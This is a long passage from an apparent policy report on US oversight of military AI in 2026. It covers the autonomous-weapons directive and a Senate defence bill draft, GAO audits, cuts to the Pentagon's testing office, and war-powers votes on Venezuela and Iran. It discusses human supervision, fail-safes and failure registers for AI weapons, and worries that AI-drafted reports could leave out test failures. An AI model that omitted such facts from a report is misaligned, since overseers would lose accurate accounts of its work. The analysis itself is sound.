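Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group must approve it again before the forces use it. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, such as supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review but not the legal check that goes with it. The Pentagon does not normally publish which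 weapons it has reviewed.

A directive is an internal Pentagon order that the secretary can rewrite and a president can order changed. An officer who ignores it has broken internal policy rather than federal law. A statute binds the secretary too and stays in force until Congress changes it. But people outside the government would struggle to sue over a breach, because few could show that a weapon's design had harmed them. In practice, enforcement of a statute on autonomous weapons would depend on Pentagon lawyers, the inspector general and the committees that control the budget. Presidents of both parties have also signed defence acts while objecting that some provisions intrude on their powers as commander-in-chief.

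### The Senate committee's text

The committee finished its draft within a week of NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the AI provisions. The table compares these provisions with the 2023 directive.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels", without a fixed definition | Same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
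| Stopping a system | Procedures to switch functions off | Human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes for manual control |
| Records | Auditable data and methods | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Realistic tests before use | Similar standard, checked by the Pentagon's independent testing office |
| Failures | No central register | Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
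| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Who can change it | The defence secretary | Congress |

Much of the draft turns existing policy into law, including the senior review. Its central phrase comes from the directive, as does most of the testing standard, which requires a weapon to work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The testing office would have to apply that standard, although the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

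The most useful additions are probably the records and the repository. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames outdated information in the Maven Smart System. The site had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, a button to stop the missile would not have helped, because the people in charge believed the target was military. A record of the data behind the choice would have shown investigators which entry was wrong and how old it was. But Maven is a decision-support system, so the rule would help in a case like this only if its final definition of a covered system includes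 software that proposes targets to a person.

The supervision rule could matter most for drones in heavily jammed areas. If jamming cuts the radio link after an operator approves a tank as a target, the directive lets the drone fly on and strike, as long as it stays within the time and area the commander intended. The Senate draft requires a way to intervene or end the attack. On a strict reading, the drone would have to break off when the link fails, while on a loose reading, its design only has to include a link, even if it isn't working at the time. The Pentagon would prefer the loose reading, and its lawyers will be the first to interpret the rule if the act doesn't settle the question.

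The draft also lets the Pentagon set part of the standard itself. Weapons would have to comply with international law, rules of engagement, treaties and "Department of Defense policy", which the secretary can change. The word "appropriate" is just as vague in a statute as in a directive. The provision would stop a new directive from abolishing the review or the means of intervention, but the Pentagon could still allow attacks that no person had individually approved. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate its effect when they write that it would effectively override the president's order to update Directive 3000.09 by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain".

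The committee's draft sets conditions on the use of autonomous weapons but also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would create a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose duties would include joint training and doctrine. The Arms Control Association concludes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, which helps explain why the Republican majority accepted rules that Democrats had written. The finished law would not indicate whether the instruction to use more of these weapons or the conditions on their use should take priority when the two conflict.

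### Whose bills went in and what stayed out

Several members had introduced bills on military AI in the months before, some in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly all the sponsors were Democrats. The committee's text mostly follows a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill.

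The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, who write for a news service in Kelly's home state of Arizona, credit him with the language on "ultimate human responsibility" and call the measure his amendment. The Arms Control Association's account is probably the better guide to the whole framework because it compares the text with several bills.

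The bar on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon originated in a bipartisan 2023 proposal by Senator Ed Markey and three House members, including the Republican Ken Buck. Congress came closer to it in the defence act for 2025, which declares that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this declaration of policy is weaker than a prohibition. The Senate draft would put into law a limit that the Biden framework contained and NSPM-11 dropped.

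The committee left out a related ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June. Targeting comes well before a launch decision. Planners choose the sites, match them with warheads and prepare a small set of options for the president, who may have only minutes to choose one during an attack. If AI had shaped those options, a person would still make the launch decision that the Senate draft protects, but would choose from a list that few people had been able to check. Defenders of AI in targeting could answer that planners have used computers for this work for decades and that better analysis might reduce civilian deaths. Those points support some uses of AI in planning, which a narrower version of Gillibrand's ban could have allowed.

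The committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other proposals from Democratic senators. Elissa Slotkin included limits on it in her AI Guardrails Act, and Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the new rules on weapons would apply, but the Pentagon would keep most of its freedom to profile Americans from purchased data. The draft would settle the weapons part of the dispute with Anthropic by law but leave most of the surveillance part open.

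This may be partly because the committee oversees weapons and the armed forces, while other committees handle intelligence and the courts that review surveillance. The chairs of those committees tend to object when a defence bill covers their subjects. The law that allowed warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad was also the subject of a separate fight, because it had expired in June 2026 and Congress had not yet renewed it.

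### Should the rules be law?

The strongest argument for a statute is that it is durable. Armies cannot plan training and suppliers cannot design products around limits that the next president might withdraw, as Trump withdrew the Biden framework.

A statute would also make it easier to hold someone responsible when a system kills civilians. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could be "legally and ethically exposed" if no clear human decision-maker was involved. The Senate draft's record-keeping provisions would help with this more than its language on responsibility, because commanders are already responsible for the attacks they order, but it is hard to establish what they knew without records.

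The administration's main argument is speed. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the order as a general instruction to the armed forces and national-security agencies to adopt AI faster. Each review takes officials' time, and logging every target choice needs storage and bandwidth that a cheap drone may not have. A rule that suits an expensive missile could make a small drone cost too much to buy in thousands.

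American officials in several administrations have also resisted binding rules in the United Nations talks. They argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that a new treaty would be premature, and that better sensors and software could spare civilians. These arguments can also be made against a domestic statute. An enemy would not be bound by the statute, and could design its jamming to exploit any weapon that must break off an attack when it loses contact with its operator.

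Definitions are another difficulty. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends an update. The Pentagon can correct a bad definition in a directive as soon as it finds one, but a bad definition in a statute may exempt the newest weapons or cover old ones, such as mines and missile defences, until Congress acts.

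This objection is weaker than it looks because Congress passes a defence act every year. If a definition causes trouble, the Pentagon can request an amendment in the next bill, as it routinely does. The argument about jamming is harder to answer. A rule that makes every drone turn back when its link fails would remove much of the value of autonomy in a war like Ukraine's. Congress could instead require the operator to set limits in advance, such as an area, a time and a type of target, and let the drone finish an attack within them.

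Other parts of the draft hardly affect speed. Keeping a register of failures does not delay a weapon's delivery, and no one has made a serious military case for letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Those rules can go into law with little drawback, while the details of supervision need more flexibility. The draft mostly follows this division, because its supervision requirements are general and leave the technical standards to the Pentagon. The drawback of that flexibility is that the Pentagon decides in each case whether it has complied.

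### The House bill and the spending bill

The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Almost all Democrats voted against it, mainly because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that by supporting anything in defence, members were "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight".

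The House and Senate bills differ in how they try to influence the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House bill as friendlier to industry and the Senate bill as more rigid in places. The House bill would restrict which contract clauses the Pentagon can apply to commercial products. Armed forces buy most language models as commercial products, so this could leave officials with fewer standard terms to impose on an AI supplier. The Senate bill has more reporting duties and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set goals. Restricting travel lets Congress put pressure on an official without cutting a programme that soldiers need.

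The House bill would tighten the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major programme goes over budget and then cancel, restructure or recertify it. The Senate draft leaves the act unchanged, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The House change would probably do little for oversight of AI, because few AI contracts are large enough to count as major programmes, and a model can perform badly while staying within budget.

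The Senate Appropriations Committee can also influence military AI, because an appropriation can forbid spending money on a particular purpose. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of 15 November, provides about $1.07 trillion. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total almost exactly at the president's request but adds some $92 billion in priority areas that include drones and counter-drone technology. The statement also criticizes the slow purchase of innovative technologies, so the committee is pressing the military to buy more drones and to buy them faster.

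Coons could use his position on the defence spending subcommittee to propose a funding ban on weapons that fail the supervision test. Such a ban would normally last one year, but a rule in the defence act can be permanent. Appropriators also tend to leave weapons policy to the armed services committees.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate did not debate its committee's draft over the summer. On 14 July Democrats blocked it in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The motion to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Democrats had written most of the AI rules in the bill they blocked. Kelly had already voted against the draft in committee because of its cost and because Trump had gone to war without Congress. The committee passed it by 18 votes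 to 9.

That left the negotiators with a bill the House had passed and a draft that only a Senate committee had approved. POGO expected in September that the Senate might enter the talks on that basis, without the full Senate having voted separately on the AI rules. The senior Republican and Democrat on each armed services committee normally settle the final text, and Reed, who advocates for the rules, is one of those four.

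By December the talks were nearly over. Majority Leader John Thune said on 3 December that the act had "come together", according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. He wanted to combine it with a stopgap budget, a farm bill and other measures before government funding ran out on 11 December. House Republican leaders wanted to pass a separate budget bill first. Senators were ready to release the text of the defence act as early as 7 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's page of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, still listed only the House's own versions.

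The main dispute in December was over money for offensive operations against Iran (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The AI rules could still have been weakened, because negotiators often settle a disputed requirement quietly by turning it into a report or a briefing. Senators were also discussing with the White House what the wider package should include. The supervision rules would be most at risk, since they conflict most directly with the administration's wish to remove barriers. The nuclear provision would be less at risk because it restricts nothing that the Pentagon says it wants to do.

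If the bill does not pass before Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the committees have to start again. Democrats won the House in November's election, so they would then control its armed services committee and could write similar rules into the House's draft. The rules would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

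## Auditors, testers and reports: how Congress checks compliance

A rule such as the Senate's proposed register of AI failures helps Congress only if members can find out whether the Pentagon follows it. Members cannot inspect a targeting system themselves, so they rely on auditors, on testers and inspectors inside the Pentagon, and on reports the law requires the department to write.

### Who looks on Congress's behalf

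The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit body. It starts a study when a committee or senior member asks for one, often through a line in the report that accompanies a bill. Its auditors interview officials and can read classified material. Most of their reports are public, but the Pentagon doesn't have to follow their recommendations.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is part of the Pentagon but reports directly to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The armed services run their own tests, and DOT&E checks whether those tests resemble combat and gives its own judgement of the results. A major weapon programme cannot go into full production until DOT&E has reported on it, so the office has more power than an auditor.

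The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct from within the department and also reports to Congress. On AI, it has looked mainly at paperwork. Its evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, covered only strategy and policy work. The inspector general said it would consider evaluating later how that office buys AI, which left GAO to review the purchases.

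### Thirteen AI purchases

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published on 13 April 2026. Auditors examined 13 AI systems at the Pentagon, the homeland security and veterans departments, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. The four Pentagon systems came from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so the results do not describe Pentagon AI in general.

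Officials at Maven, one of the four, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the program without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software quickly. They then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries because the requirements in the contracts were not clear enough. An auditor in those early years would also have had little in the contracts to check Maven against. Officials have since added performance measures to follow-on contracts.

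Another was Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle. The Army rejected one proposal that priced the AI licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have added more than $500 million a year to the cost of the vehicles. Officials in all the agencies also reported having too few experts and difficulty testing AI before and after signing contracts.

GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. GAO recommended that they do so and share the results, including useful contract clauses. All four, including the Pentagon, agreed. This should help officials write better contracts, but it helps Congress little because the study did not examine how accurately any of the systems worked. The testing office is responsible for judging whether a weapon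 works.

### The testing office after the cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He said the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the change. Between January and June 2026, auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials, including the action officers who assess individual weapons. The table shows the authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and excludes military staff.

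| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 were probably in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which covered emerging technologies. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes both closures. The office lost fewer people than the fall from 126 posts to 30 suggests, because only 106 of the posts were filled. But it also lost its contractors' support, and the Office of Senator Warren (2026) put the cut to its budget at almost 80 per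 cent.

The number of weapon programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office also dropped some because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and a shortage of staff may have made that decision easier.

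The middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route that skips many of the usual steps, is a bigger gap in the oversight of AI. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, yet by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110, according to Defense News. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. New drones and software are likely to take the fast routes because the military wants them quickly.

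Action officers also said that they now had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know. They said the office was short of expertise in areas including electronic warfare, which covers jamming, so it may struggle to judge what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. The Senate draft would also require the office to check tests of autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the office had six civilian posts for all of air warfare.

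The Pentagon sent GAO only technical comments, so Hegseth's original memorandum remains the main defence of the cuts. GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes. It documented a risk but did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden defect. This is weak reassurance, because the office that would find such defects now has fewer people.

GAO made no formal recommendations but left Congress several points to consider, such as whether to require the office by law to oversee middle-tier programmes. Congress had separately ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the report was late.

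### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon uses the term Responsible AI for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. In 2022 it divided this work into 64 tasks, which the AI office coordinates and the armed services and defence agencies mostly carry out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined progress on these tasks. Auditors worked on it for two years and asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, to answer a survey on one AI use each. The Pentagon had 378 such uses in February 2026, so the survey covers only examples.

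The AI office could employ ten people on Responsible AI, including an ethicist, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Officials said the office was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete.

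Nine of the ten organisations surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But four said that no requirements for their chosen system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor its output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much of the targeting work takes place. An Air Force respondent said there was too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

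GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing gap, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. The Pentagon had also accepted all seven recommendations in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and it carried out six. The remaining one, on who is responsible for what when parts of the department work together on AI, was still open in August 2026. Officials expected to finish it by April 2027, five years after agreeing to it. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

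The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as an attempt to create an "empowered" office. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it work "much more quickly". That may be true of delivering AI to the forces, but it does not address GAO's point about the people who check it. The department's January 2026 strategy also changed what Responsible AI means by requiring models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military uses, so a supplier's refusal to allow autonomous attacks now counts as a defect.

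### Reports that AI helps to write

Congress gets most of its routine information from reports that the Pentagon must write, such as the yearly report on autonomous weapons that the 2025 defence act introduced. The Pentagon counted 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO (2022). Some call for a briefing rather than a document. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) found delays, duplication and fragmentation in how the Pentagon handled the requests.

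The Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of the reports. Michael said he could load the relevant papers into a model and in five hours get a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Another official, Jacob Glassman, recalled asking a short-staffed team to write a report with GenAI.mil. The team told him it was the best they had written in five years.

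Both stories come from officials with a reason to promote the tool, and Rogelberg's account of them mentions no check by anyone outside the team. Glassman did not say which report he meant. The department did not answer Rogelberg's request for comment.

Five hours may be enough to check every figure in a short draft against its source, but not to read all the papers behind the draft, so nobody may notice what the model left out, such as a test failure. A committee's staff can at least question an invented number because they can see it in the report. Under the old method, the analyst who wrote the report had to read the papers and would probably have called the programme office if two of them disagreed.

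Reports written entirely by people have faults too. Officials can copy last year's text or deliberately leave out bad news, and a model that summarises every paper it receives might include details that a cautious official would cut. For a routine list of contracts, AI drafting seems a clear improvement. For a report on whether autonomous weapons passed their reviews, a committee could ask the Pentagon to name the official who checked the text and to attach the documents the model used. Otherwise, members might not know that a supplier's own model had drafted the account of military AI they were reading.

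### Following Maven's money

Congress controls defence spending through budget tables in which each line normally names a programme, but Maven, a major AI system, became hard to find in them. The Pentagon started it in 2017 under the name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and the research money appeared in the public tables under that name, so a member who searched for "Maven" would have missed it. The department later moved much of the work to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and has a classified budget. Some members and staff can still see the figures, but the public and most of Congress cannot.

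The software that commanders use has a different source of funding. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million. The Pentagon chooses which funds to use for each order under the contract, so the cost can be spread over several budget lines, and Congress did not need to vote on the higher ceiling. Calculating Maven's total cost would mean combining the classified budget with orders under the Army contract. GAO found in April 2026 that the programme's own officials were still studying costs to produce a comprehensive estimate.

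Other AI spending is hard to follow for similar reasons. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, which are hard to identify within general budget lines. Buying AI as a service makes sense because a model needs constant updating and assessment. GAO has also found that flexible agreements like those the labs signed in July 2025 risk reducing accountability and transparency.

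Congress also funds military AI through one-off budget laws. The large tax and spending law of July 2025, passed outside the yearly defence bills, provided about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, by GAO's count. Much of its defence money remains available until September 2029. A single sentence in the law provides $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems. Members voted for that sum, but it does not go through the yearly review in which a committee can ask about the results of the last instalment and cut the next one.

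A complete inventory of military AI would help, but the law does not require the Pentagon to publish one. In 2022 GAO found that the department's internal inventory left out classified work, and recommended a plan for collecting full inventory and budget data. GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon produced the plan. Congress could instead ask for a simpler yearly table of every budget line and contract that pays for each major AI system, with a classified annex.

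### Has Congress lost its grip?

Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, argue that Congress has failed to restrain the executive, above all at the Pentagon. They write that many Republicans fear the president will back a rival in their next primary election, and that the administration has disputed or ignored limits that Congress wrote into the 2026 defence act. They point out that Congress cannot directly enforce such limits against a department that disobeys, so it has to use its control of funding, hearings or, at the extreme, impeachment.

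The record on AI supports much of this. Hegseth cut an office that Congress had created, the office missed the deadline for explaining the effects, and in his letters on Anthropic he named none of the alternatives that the law required him to discuss. But the Senate committee called in GAO, whose auditors obtained the staffing figures. The testing office also regained 15 posts after the first cut, although the public record does not show that pressure from Congress was the reason. Cassidy and Swick themselves think that Congress has quietly built useful tools into the 2026 act and the drafts for 2027.

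Another criticism is that Congress weakens its own oversight by asking for too much. Federal News Network referred to "untold thousands of man-hours" when it introduced an interview about the Pentagon's reports with Elizabeth Field, then a director at GAO. If each of the 1,429 requirements of 2020 had taken 200 hours, the total would have been about 286,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 140 people in a department of about 3.5 million. That is a small burden for the Pentagon as a whole, but reporting is a heavy one for specialist offices, because the three people working on Responsible AI may be the only ones able to answer a committee's questions about it.

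The stronger part of the criticism is that committees demanding more than a thousand reports a year cannot read them all closely, so a department has little to fear from sending one late or empty. Both criticisms can be true, since Congress requires many reports but does little to enforce the requirements. It could drop the requirements that nobody uses and attach a penalty to the few that matter, as the Senate's 2027 draft does by limiting officials' travel.

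How closely Congress checks compliance will depend heavily on who runs the committees in January. Sampson (2026), in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*, reports that Adam Smith wants to lead the House Armed Services Committee again and has called for greater scrutiny of the administration's military operations abroad. If Democrats win a majority and he becomes chair, he could issue subpoenas, which he had no power to do in 2026.

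## Who approves the use of force when AI helps choose the targets

Auditors and testers can tell Congress whether the Pentagon bought a targeting system sensibly and whether it works, but they have no say in whether the country goes to war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but makes the president commander-in-chief, and presidents have often ordered attacks without asking Congress. In 1973, after years of fighting in Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto to regain some control.

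### The War Powers Resolution step by step

The law asks the president to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities "in every possible instance". Once an operation has begun without a declaration of war, three rules apply:

1. Within 48 hours, the president must report to Congress on the reasons for the operation, its legal basis, and its expected scope and duration.
2. The president must end the operation within 60 days of that report, or of the day it was due, unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline. If the troops need more time to withdraw safely, the president can take another 30 days.
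3. At any time, Congress can order the forces out by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

The third rule lost most of its force in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot bind the executive with a vote that the president has no chance to veto. The Court has never applied that ruling to the War Powers Resolution, but many lawyers now treat a concurrent resolution as nonbinding. Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Trump vetoed two, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and Congress overrode neither veto. A president can therefore continue a war with the support of slightly more than a third of one chamber.

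Presidents have usually sent the reports while denying that the law can limit their power. They call the reports "consistent with" the law, and only Gerald Ford, in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60 days. The Justice Department also holds that a president may use force without Congress if it serves an important national interest and its nature, scope and duration fall short of a war. In 1999 the Clinton administration bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it, although the 1973 law rules out inferring approval from a funding bill.

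### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The legal argument that matters most for unmanned weapons dates from 2011. The United States and its allies began bombing Libya on 19 March, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 20 May without a vote in Congress to authorise the campaign. The Obama administration continued anyway, and in June it told Congress that American forces were not in "hostilities", a word the law does not define.

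Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the 2011 Libya campaign did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. He argued that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. By then the United States mostly refuelled allied aircraft and supplied intelligence, though its own planes and Predator drones made occasional strikes. According to press reports, Obama adopted Koh's view against the advice of the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. On 24 June the House refused to authorise the campaign but also refused to cut off money for it.

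Koh's second point depends only on the risk to Americans, which an unmanned campaign almost removes. His other points would still exclude heavy bombing, so he was not claiming that drones are exempt. But a government could use his argument to justify years of small strikes from ships offshore.

In September 2025, US forces began killing people on boats that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. As the 60 days ran out, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told members of Congress that the law did not apply, according to press reports. He argued that drones carried out most of the strikes and the people on the boats could not hit back at American forces. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* lists questions for officials about the strikes.

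The wording gives this reading some support, because the law covers the introduction of "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and a drone is equipment. The drafting history weighs against it, because the House committee that wrote the law chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", one that could include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. The reading also treats the law as protecting only soldiers. Congress had other reasons to want a vote, such as the risk of a wider war and the deaths of foreign civilians, and these apply whether or not a pilot is on board. If the reading prevails, every advance in autonomy that moves Americans away from the enemy will weaken Congress's claim to a vote.

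### Venezuela: a raid without a vote

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to the United States for trial. The administration did not tell Congress beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the mission was too sensitive for advance notice and described it as a law-enforcement operation with military support. The raid lasted hours, so it did not reach the 60-day limit.

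On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further force in Venezuela, with five Republicans joining the Democrats. Two of the five changed their minds after assurances from the administration. On 14 January the Senate decided by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, that the resolution did not qualify for a fast-track vote because no American troops were fighting in Venezuela. A House resolution failed on 22 January in a 215 to 215 tie.

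All three votes took place before the public heard that AI had played a part. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Anthropic asked a contractor about that use, and the question later became part of its dispute with the Pentagon. Published accounts don't make clear what Claude did. It could have done anything from translating messages to helping plan the attack.

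### Iran: repeated votes, no binding limit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Congress had not authorised the campaign, but members forced a series of votes on ending it.

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | Rejected, 47 to 53 |
| 5 March | House | Rejected, 212 to 219 |
| 15 April | Senate | Rejected |
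| 16 April | House | Rejected, 213 to 214 |
| May | Senate | Advanced on a procedural vote |
| 3 June | House | Passed, 215 to 208 |
| 23 June | Senate | Passed the House's resolution, 50 to 48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Rejected a separate resolution |
| Late July | House | Passed a second resolution |
| Late July | Senate | Procedural vote failed |

Early votes on the Iran war powers resolutions split largely along party lines. In the Senate on 4 March, Rand Paul was the only Republican in favour and John Fetterman the only Democrat against, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). The Algemeiner's *US House, Senate Reject War Powers Resolution, Back Trump on Iran Campaign* (2026) reports a largely party-line vote in the House a day later. By April the margin in the House was a single vote, with one member voting present, according to The Philadelphia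 Inquirer's *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end ‘hostilities’ in Iran* (2026).

The 60 days ended on 1 May at the latest. On 3 June, hours before the House passed its resolution, Rubio told its foreign affairs committee that Epic Fury was over and that the United States was making "completely defensive" strikes, according to The American Legion (2026). Fighting continued in bouts. If each bout counts as a new operation, the 60 days start again each time and may never run out. The Reagan administration treated its 1987 and 1988 clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in much the same way.

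Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) describes the June concurrent resolution as not legally binding. Four Republicans in each chamber supported it. Trump criticised the Senate's vote, and the next day senators reversed course on a separate resolution, according to NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026). In July the Senate vote failed with four Republicans absent, two of whom, Paul and Lisa Murkowski, had supported earlier resolutions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then announced a resolution to sue the administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He could rely on the text of the 1973 law, which requires the president to withdraw forces when a concurrent resolution so directs, while the administration could rely on *Chadha*. Courts have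 generally dismissed war-powers suits by individual members, though a suit by the whole House might do better.

These resolutions gave members a choice between stopping the campaign and letting it continue. Press accounts mention no clause on how the military chose its targets, so a member who supported the war but distrusted the targeting software could not use the resolutions to oppose the software alone.

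### What Maven and the language models did

Officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said in a March video reported by DefenseScoop that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

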